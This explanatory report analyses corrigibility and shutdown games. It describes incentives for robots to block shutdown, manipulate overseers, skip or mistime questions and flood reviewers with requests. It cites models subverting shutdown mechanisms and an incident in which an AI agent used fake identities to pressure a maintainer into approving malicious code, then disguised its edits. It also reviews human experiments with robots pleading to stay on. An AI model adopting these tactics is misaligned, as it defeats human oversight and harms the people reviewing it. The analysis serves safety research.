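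If a constraint captures vigilance only approximately, the robot still gains from any manipulation that the test misses. Soares and colleagues criticise designs that add penalties for deception to an objective that otherwise favours it for the same reason. The robot has an incentive to search for ways of changing people's beliefs that fall outside the designers' definition of deception. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest using indifference methods alongside other safeguards, to remove the incentive to lie before relying on a test to catch lies.

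### Blocking or causing the shutdown

The December 2025 paper in which Benavoli and colleagues discuss incomplete preferences also contains a shutdown game with a different kind of objective. In the game, the human has told the robot either to shut down or to stay on. The robot can leave things as they are, block the shutdown and carry out some task, shut itself down, or defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues partly have in mind experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, in which 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

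The goal is a robot that never blocks a shutdown the human has ordered, never causes one she has not, and has preferences between tasks that are independent of its preferences about shutdown. Under standard assumptions, independence means the robot's utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. Proposition 6 shows that the robot can then meet the first two requirements for every possible task only if the shutdown part depends on what the human ordered. For example, if the shutdown part always gave 5 more points for staying on than for shutting down, the robot would block some shutdowns she had ordered, and if it always gave 5 more for shutting down, the robot would cause some she had not.

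The robot therefore needs a bonus for obeying whichever order the human gave. For one task worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough, because the robot can gain at most 10 by disobeying. But with three such tasks, it could gain up to 30. No finite bonus is large enough for every possible number of tasks, and an infinite bonus would make every task look equally good, since infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 10.

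Benavoli and colleagues solve this by ranking two utilities in strict priority. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the order, and considers the value of the task only to break ties. No amount of task value can outweigh compliance, but the robot can still tell good tasks from bad ones. They call such utilities non-Archimedean because they lack the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, that enough small gains add up to more than any large one.

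They recommend building this ranking into the robot because it would be hard to learn from people's choices. If the training data did not record which order the human had given, the robot would learn only whether people usually prefer shutdown. It would then tend to cause shutdowns if people usually prefer them, and to block them otherwise.

Only the strict ranking stops the robot from blocking or causing a shutdown. Incomplete preferences, the other main idea in the paper, matter when the human cannot rank two tasks, because the robot then has no grounds to override her choice between them. Benavoli and colleagues note that designers could combine the two ideas.

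Strict priority can be a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else could never drive a car, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think the order to shut down is easier to rank first, because its meaning is fairly clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But a robot may be uncertain whether it will manage to comply. If it ranks compliance strictly first, it will give up any amount of task value to raise its chance of success from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. Soares and colleagues had warned of a robot that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else and wasted resources on checking it again and again.

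The game also assumes that the human's order is exogenous, meaning that the robot can block or cause the shutdown but cannot affect what she orders. Suppose instead that she would order a shutdown 40% of the time, and that the robot could talk her out of it every time. The task is worth 10 if the robot stays on and 0 if it shuts down. The robot would comply with her order whether or not it manipulated her, so the two policies tie on compliance. It then manipulates her, because doing so has an expected task value of 10, compared with 6 for leaving her alone.

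A robot that puts compliance ahead of its task could also have a reason to manipulate the human. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of failing when it tried to shut down, and no chance of failing to stay on, it would comply more reliably with a human who never ordered a shutdown. It would therefore prevent the order, whatever the effect on the task. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they have left out time, and that a robot might give something up now in order to manipulate the shutdown button later.

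Some researchers would accept a robot that wants to be shut down. Goldstein (2024) argues in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that such a robot would press its own off button if it could, so one that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of doing harm. A robot that could not reach the button would have a reason to manipulate people into pressing it, as Soares and colleagues had warned, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious than they did.

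To prevent both kinds of manipulation, designers could combine strict priority with causal indifference. The robot would first compare how reliably it complied with each order if someone set the order from outside, and then compare task values as if the order had been to stay on. It would gain nothing by talking the human into or out of a shutdown, and it would not disobey for any gain in task value. But it would still manipulate her for a bonus of 0.01, as in Example 25, because neither comparison includes the manipulation's effect on her decision.

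## A human who is slow, costly to ask or absent

Indifference methods are designed for a robot that might influence the human's answer. But a robot can also avoid her decision by not asking, or by asking when she has no time to answer. The original off-switch game doesn't model this problem, because in it she answers immediately and asking her doesn't reduce the payoff.

### The price of an answer

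Suppose that waiting for the human costs c, which comes out of the shared payoff. The cost covers her time and attention, and anything lost through the delay. If she is rational, the incentive to defer becomes

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − c − max{E[U], 0}

In the +10/−10 example, Δ is 6 − c − 2 = 4 − c, so the robot stops deferring once c exceeds 4. A more confident robot stops at a lower c. If it thinks the plan is good with probability p, Δ is 10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, minus c. When c is 0.5, the robot defers only while p is between 5% and 95%. When c is 0.1, the range is 1% to 99%. For any c above zero, a robot that grows ever more certain whether the plan is good will eventually stop deferring.

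If the robot's confidence is justified, this is what the human would want. When the plan is 99% likely to be good, her answer is worth 0.1 on average, so she would not want to be asked if that lowered her payoff by more than 0.1. An overconfident robot, however, undervalues her answer. If the true probability is 0.6 and the robot believes it is 0.9, it values her answer at 1 when the answer is worth 4. If asking lowers her payoff by 2, the robot acts without asking, and she gets 2 on average instead of the 4 she would get if it asked.

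Neth's question about robots with unusual decision rules also arises again once waiting carries a penalty of c. Waiting previously did at least as well as the alternatives for every value of U, but now it does worse than acting if the plan is good and worse than switching off if the plan is bad. A robot that judged each option by its worst outcome would compare −10 for acting, −c for waiting and 0 for switching off, so it would switch itself off however small c was.

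### One question or many

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes the assumptions that feedback is free, that the game lasts one round and that the human is rational. The post argues that people make more mistakes about a long plan than about a single action, so a robot with long plans has more reason to disregard their feedback. It suggests that the human approve only plans in which the robot checks with her before each small step. She may then judge every step accurately, but the number of questions, and with it the cost of feedback, grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

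Suppose the human errs 20% of the time when she judges the +10/−10 plan as a whole. Asking her one question is then worth 4 − c. Suppose also that she can tell without error whether the plan is good if the robot splits it into 20 steps and asks about each. Asking all 20 questions is then worth 6 − 20c, which is better only if c is below about 0.1. At c = 0.2, the 20 questions are worth 2, no more than acting at once, while the single question is worth 3.8.

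The post gives the example of a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a sofa cushion. The post concludes that the best robot will probably reject plans that require constant asking, and so will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking. The argument is informal, and the post does not calculate how often the robot would ask.

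A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* doubted that small steps are always easier to judge. Someone who approved a robot's internet traffic one bit at a time would have little idea what the bits would do. One of the post's writers agreed, and added that nobody knows how to choose the right scale for an action in general. "Make paperclips" could count as a single action, but so could running a paperclip factory or bending one piece of wire.

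The post leaves open whether a robot that skips a question is still corrigible. Such a robot gives the human no chance to stop the action in advance, but it would shut off if she told it to. This protects her only if she notices the problem in time and can give the command without being asked. The post's adviser prefers a robot that asks only when it is really uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. That condition rules out the overconfident robot above.

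The robot in the post's 100-round example at least dropped the plan that the human had rejected, but a robot that skips the question to save time or effort carries out its plan whether the plan is good or bad.

### An answer that comes too late

The examples from here through the discussion of early harm are this report's own. Suppose a rational human finishes her review before a deadline with probability q, whatever the plan is worth. The value of waiting depends on what happens if she misses the deadline.

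If the plan goes ahead by default, waiting is worth 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q, which is never less than the 2 the robot gets by acting at once. If the robot stays off by default, waiting is worth 6q, so a robot that can bypass her will do so when q is below 1/3.

| Chance that she answers in time | Value of waiting if the plan proceeds by default | Value of waiting if the robot stays off by default |
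|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

Staying off when the human doesn't answer in time gives the robot a reason to bypass a slow human, even though it seems the more cautious default. The robot waits only if the probability q that she answers in time is at least 2 − 1/p, where p is its confidence in the action. This threshold rises with the robot's confidence, from 33% at p = 0.6 to 89% at p = 0.9 and 99% at p = 0.99.

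The other default, under which the plan proceeds if she doesn't answer, avoids this problem only because it repeats what the robot would have done without her. If she is absent (q = 0), the robot asks permission every time and then carries out every plan, including the 40% that are bad. When the robot expects a plan to be bad on average, this default is the one that can give it a reason not to wait. At p = 0.4, a robot whose plan proceeds by default would rather switch itself off if q is below 1/3, while one that stays off by default always has a reason to wait.

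Designers could instead have the robot hold the plan until the human answers. Suppose each hour of delay lowers the payoff by 0.5, and in any hour she answers with probability r. She takes 1/r hours on average, so waiting is worth 6 − 0.5/r, and the robot does better by acting without her answer if r is below 1/8. If the robot doesn't know whether she is there, each hour without an answer makes it more likely that she is absent. A robot that was right to start waiting may therefore go ahead later without an answer.

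### When the robot picks the moment

A robot that chooses when to ask can change q, the probability that the human answers in time. If she is rational, a higher q makes waiting more valuable, whichever default applies when she doesn't answer. A robot that shares her payoff will then ask early and when she is free.

The robot's preference can reverse if it thinks the human decides badly and the plan proceeds by default. If she misses the deadline, the plan runs regardless of its value, just as it would if the robot had successfully pressured her. The robot therefore prefers a missed deadline under the same conditions in which it prefers successful pressure.

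If the human errs 20% of the time, the overconfident robot values a timely answer at 7 and a missed deadline at 8, so it sends its request at three in the morning. This reduces the human's average payoff from 4 to 2, even though the robot asked for permission, would have obeyed a refusal and told her nothing false, and her judgement is unchanged.

If the robot stays off by default, it gains nothing when the human misses the deadline. But this robot would then prefer to act at once, which it values at 8, so the default works only if designers can also prevent it from bypassing her.

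The robot can also make review less likely by sending more requests. Suppose the human has time to review 20 requests a day and the robot has 20 real plans. If it adds 80 trivial requests and she picks at random, her chance of reviewing any given plan falls from 100% to 20%. The overconfident robot estimates that this raises the value of each real plan from 7 to 7.8, but the true value falls from 4 to 2.4. A penalty of more than 0.2 per request would remove the robot's incentive to add trivial requests, but would also discourage useful questions.

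Repeating a question can be just as harmful. Asking for confirmation before obeying an order can catch the human's slips, but a robot that keeps asking until she says yes exploits them. Suppose it asks up to three times and accepts the first yes, and her 20% error rate applies independently each time. She then approves 99.2% of good plans and 48.8% of bad ones, instead of 80% and 20%. If the true p is 0.6, the gain from approving more good plans cancels the loss from approving more bad ones, and the average payoff stays at 4. The overconfident robot expects 8.44, more than it expects from disabling the switch.

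### Harm before the command arrives

Instead of asking first, a robot could start the plan and let the human stop it if she objects. Suppose she always notices a bad plan, but only after it has done a share f of its harm. Starting at once is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10f = 6 − 4f

Asking first is worth 6 − c. With c = 1, the robot does better to start without permission if she can stop a bad plan before it has done a quarter of its harm. That may be sensible for plans that unfold slowly enough for her to intervene. If all the harm comes at the first step, f is 1 and starting without permission gives her 2, the same as with a disabled switch, so the robot's obedience is worth nothing to her.

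The overconfident robot would start much more readily. With the same cost of asking, it values starting at 9 − f and asking at 8, so it starts even if nearly all the harm comes before she can react. In that case her true payoff is close to 2, whereas asking would have given her 5.

By starting early, the robot can also change which command is best for her. Suppose a bad plan is worth −10 if it finishes and −15 if she stops it halfway, as when a surgeon abandons an operation after the first incision. A rational human would have refused the plan at the outset, but once it is halfway done she lets it finish. Carey and Everitt's requirement of caution rules this out, as it did for the chatbot that held the business records.

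### A game of asking and overseeing

*The Oversight Game*, from October 2025, makes the human's attention part of the model. In each round, the robot's policy, which is already trained and stays fixed, proposes an action, and the robot either acts on it or asks the human. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee the robot, without seeing the robot's choice.

| | The human trusts | The human oversees |
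|---|---|---|
| The robot acts | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| The robot asks | The proposed action runs | She can allow it, replace it or shut the robot down |

In this game, the human cannot override a robot that has chosen to act, even if she is watching. If the robot asks and she is not paying attention, the action goes ahead by default.

The paper reduces its game to a version of the off-switch game by assuming that the human always oversees the robot and can only permit its action or shut it down. It also assumes that the world has three states (the start, the result of the action, and shutdown) and that nothing after the first move earns any reward. The reduced game keeps the robot's choice between acting and waiting, but leaves out its option to switch itself off. The robot also no longer needs to be uncertain about what the human wants in order to defer,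 because it learns to ask from the game's rewards.

**The main guarantee.** Theorem 1 concerns a robot that switches from asking to acting in one state while everything else about both players' behaviour stays the same. If the switch does not lower the robot's value, it does not lower the human's either. The theorem has two conditions:

- the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that a single function, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes policy;
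- the "ask-burden" assumption holds, meaning that the part of the human's value outside the potential does not fall when the robot acts instead of asking.

The proof has two steps. First, if the robot's value does not fall, neither does the potential. Second, the human's value is the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the robot's policy. Under the ask-burden assumption, this remainder does not fall, so the human's value does not fall either.

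These conditions assume most of what the theorem concludes. The change in the remainder equals the human's gain from the switch minus the robot's gain. The ask-burden assumption therefore requires her to gain at least as much as the robot, so she cannot lose unless the robot does. Designers can meet both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, but then the guarantee holds trivially.

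The paper also covers players whose rewards differ. If each player's reward has a private component of at most κ per round, a switch that benefits the robot can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on each round relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.5, the limit is 200, which is four times the penalty for a safety violation in the paper's simulations, so the limit offers little protection.

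Theorem 1 also holds the human's policy fixed. It does not cover someone who stops checking after noticing that the robot rarely asks, although unwarranted trust is one of the dangers that motivate the paper.

In the second main result, the players share a reward that penalises unsafe actions, questions and acts of oversight. The human must be able to recognise unsafe actions, but needn't know how to do the task. If a safe joint policy exists and the penalty for unsafe actions is large enough, the best joint policy is safe and keeps the total penalty for questions and oversight as low as safety allows.

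The penalty may have to be very large. A later version of the paper assumes that every unsafe policy has at least some probability η of causing a violation, and requires the penalty to exceed the combined charges divided by (1 − γ)η. With charges of 0.1 and 0.05, γ = 0.99 and η = 1%, the penalty must exceed 1,500. (The printed proof ignores the discount on violations that happen later, so the true requirement is higher.)

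### Testing the game on simulated overseers

The first experiment in *The Oversight Game* used a 15-by-15 grid divided into four rooms. A robot learned an efficient route across it, and the experimenters then made a random quarter of the open squares off limits, including many on the robot's route. The robot then learned when to ask, and a simulated human learned when to oversee, with a penalty of 50 for each violation. Whenever the robot asked and the human oversaw, the robot made a random safe move.

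Both players were cautious at first and later intervened mainly near the forbidden squares. Violations fell to zero and the robot still reached its goal, though by a longer route. In a related test, the human's penalty for overseeing was ten times the robot's penalty for asking. The robot asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, so she must have left at least about a fifth of its questions unanswered. The players still avoided every hazard.

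The second experiment used ToolEmu, a collection of 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email. Claude Opus 4.5 converted them into decision problems with about ten states each, two of them risky on average. In one scenario, a host asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 pm. The assistant might admit the wrong people or grant access that never expires.

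Asking and overseeing each cost 3. In the smart-lock scenario, never asking is worth −32 on average and asking at every step about −18. Asking only at the two risky points is worth about 10.5. (The paper gives 21, but that figure leaves out some of the charges and the chance that the task halts early.)

Copies of the language model Qwen3-30B, each with its own training, played the robot and the human. Across ten successful runs, the robot asked in 99.2% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw in 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones. Training made both more selective, since they had started at around 85% in risky states and 40–50% in safe ones.

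The experiments show that two learning programs can coordinate their checks when a violation leaves both worse off. They provide much less evidence about a human who is slow or absent, because the simulated human in the ToolEmu tests made a choice at every step, and whenever both players chose to check a risky action, the check led to a safe outcome. The robot also couldn't choose when to ask its questions, or use up the human's time by sending extra ones.

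## How far people's decisions can be moved in practice

The overseers in those experiments were programs that responded only to their rewards, whereas people also respond to sympathy, surprise and argument. The most direct evidence about shutdown comes from a few small experiments in which a robot asked people not to switch it off.

### A robot that begs to stay on

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 89 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. They planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Some met a sociable Nao that joked and talked about itself, and others met a businesslike one. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that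 they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao objected, begging them not to and saying it was scared that the light would never come back. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, and its plea was scripted.

Technical problems spoiled four sessions. Among the other 85 people, 13 of the 43 who heard the plea left the robot on (30%), compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it (2%). The difference is 28 percentage points, though with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 43 points. Whether Nao had been sociable or businesslike did not significantly affect this choice.

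It did affect how long people hesitated. The table gives the average number of seconds before people first tried to switch Nao off, leaving out those who never tried.

| | Nao begged | Nao said nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable Nao | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Businesslike Nao | 14.4 | 4.3 |

The plea caused a clear delay only when the robot had been businesslike, although Horstmann and colleagues had expected the sociable robot to cause the longest delay. They suggest that the outburst puzzled people who had seen no earlier sign of emotion from the robot. People who were keen on technology also hesitated longer after a plea, perhaps because they were curious about what Nao would do next. A pause is therefore weak evidence that someone is reluctant to switch a robot off, though even ten extra seconds could matter if the robot is driving a car.

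Nao did not resist anyone who pressed the button, so a test that checked only compliance would have missed its influence. In the terms of the off-switch game, the plea was pressure that changed the decision of about 29% of the people who would otherwise have switched Nao off. If a plea worked equally well on the rational human in the +10/−10 example, she would allow 29% of bad plans, and the value of waiting for her would fall from 6 to about 4.9.

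The experiment does not show that a plea would work that well when something is at stake. Leaving Nao on did no harm, so doing it was not a lapse in vigilance. Of the 14 people who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will, but three said they had been free to choose. Some gave more than one reason. On average, participants rated the experimenter's announcement about halfway between a request and a free choice.

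### When someone has told people to switch it off

In an earlier study, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a tabletop robot with an expressive face. The experimenter then told them by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, and it immediately begged them not to. The participants already knew that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off anyway.

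Participants took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off the iCat robot if it had been intelligent and agreeable during the game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. These averages come from groups of 8 and 11 people. The experiment shows that a robot's earlier behaviour can delay a shutdown, but not how much the robot's begging added to the delay, because iCat begged in every session.

The closest thing to a repeat of the Nao experiment comes from Hungary. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 people before a task with Nao to switch the robot off afterwards. Nao then asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark, and a third left it on.

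| Experiment | People | What the experimenter said | Did the robot beg? | Share who left it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | 38 | Switch it off (said just before the plea) | Yes | 0% |
| Horstmann and colleagues | 43 | You can switch it off if you like | Yes | 30% |
| Horstmann and colleagues | 42 | You can switch it off if you like | No | 2% |
| Őrsi and colleagues | 106 | Switch it off (said before the task) | Yes | 33% |

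The people in Hungary also had a clear instruction, so the instruction alone does not explain why everyone switched iCat off. Timing may have mattered, since people had only just heard the instruction when iCat pleaded with them. But the robots and tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether timing made the difference. Horstmann and colleagues describe another experiment in which people obeyed the experimenter. It repeated one of Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience with a robot in place of the person receiving electric shocks. The experimenter urged on anyone who wanted to stop, and every participant gave the robot the maximum shock, compared with 40% in Milgram's version.

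The Hungarian experiment also varied how much control people had over Nao. Some supervised it, some worked with it as equals, and some only talked with it. *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (Őrsi, 2024), a summary of Őrsi's doctoral thesis, reports that the share who left the robot on ranged from 29% to 36% across the three groups. Őrsi concludes that the effect does not depend on the situation. This conclusion is too strong, because an experiment with about 35 people in each group could easily miss a difference of 20 points. Nao also begged in all three groups, so the only estimate of what would have happened without a plea comes from the German experiment.

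Supervisors who rejected the plea did so faster than other people, but there is no sign that they rejected it more often. People with more positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave Nao on. If that also holds outside the laboratory, the people most willing to work with a robot may be among those it can most easily persuade to leave it on.

A robot can also affect how people feel about a shutdown without saying anything. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch, and then asked them to turn it off. For half of them, the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, while for the other half it slowly folded itself up before shutting down. Of the 20 who saw it collapse, 17 described the movement in negative terms such as "dying", compared with 3 of the 20 who saw it fold. These impressions were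 recorded after the students had pressed the switch, so the results do not show whether seeing the arm collapse would make someone slower to switch it off the next time.

### Arguments from AI systems

Nao had only one line, but an AI system that can hold a conversation has many more ways to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though stronger models now exist.

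The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of human persuaders did worse, even with cash prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The AI systems' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
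| Returning debaters, coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The lead over the coached debaters is measured against the AI systems in the same experiment, and the other leads against an average across experiments.)

Shutdown is a yes-or-no decision, so the share of people who changed sides is more relevant than the average shift. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

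The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when a larger share of its claims was false. If the same holds for someone deciding whether to stop a robot, her decision will depend partly on how much the robot says, and less on whether its plan is good. A truthfulness rule like Nayebi's would prohibit only the false claims.

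Hackenburg and colleagues also made the AI systems write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The number of claims fell to about 12, and the systems became only as persuasive as the coached debaters, instead of more persuasive. Even so, the limit removed only about 30% of the original effect. People also felt that they had learned less. A similar limit on a robot would therefore make it worse at explaining its plans as well as at arguing for them.

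In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with the control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Part of that gap came from people giving larger amounts, which has no counterpart in a yes-or-no decision to allow or stop a plan. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers.

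When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, an initial 12.9-point shift in opinion had shrunk to 1.9 points. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no detectable effect on a new decision to give. That the effect fades is little protection against a robot that needs only one approval, since the robot gains even if the human changes her mind an hour later. The fading helps more if she can still stop the plan at that point.

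These results are only indirect evidence about shutdown decisions. The participants were paid to take part, had little to lose by being persuaded, and were mostly discussing political questions on which informed people disagree. Someone overseeing a robot may have logs or test results to check, and may be wary of anything it says in its own favour. But telling her that she is dealing with a machine may not make her wary. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

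### An agent that put pressure on a maintainer

Experimenters wrote Nao's plea, and Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI systems to persuade. Neither set of experiments shows that a system would choose to influence people, or that training on people's ratings would teach it to mislead them. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, offers some evidence on the first point.

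According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Most were part of one sustained effort by an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public software project, where a human maintainer had to approve the change. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

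The maintainer was in much the same position as the human in the off-switch game, because the agent needed the maintainer's approval for its plan. After asking for approval, the agent tried to influence the answer. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. But the maintainer was deciding about a piece of code, not whether to shut the agent down, so the incident does not show that an agent would use the same methods to stay on.

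An agent that can pass itself off as several people can change a reviewer's decision even if she reasons well. Suppose she thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being good, and then hears two other people approve it, each of whom is right 80% of the time. If they judged it independently, she should raise her estimate to 96%. If the agent invented both of them, their approval is not evidence that the plan is good, and she should stay at 60%.

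The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI is not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

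The maintainer's refusal shows that people can resist this kind of pressure, but one refusal is weak evidence of how often they would. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.
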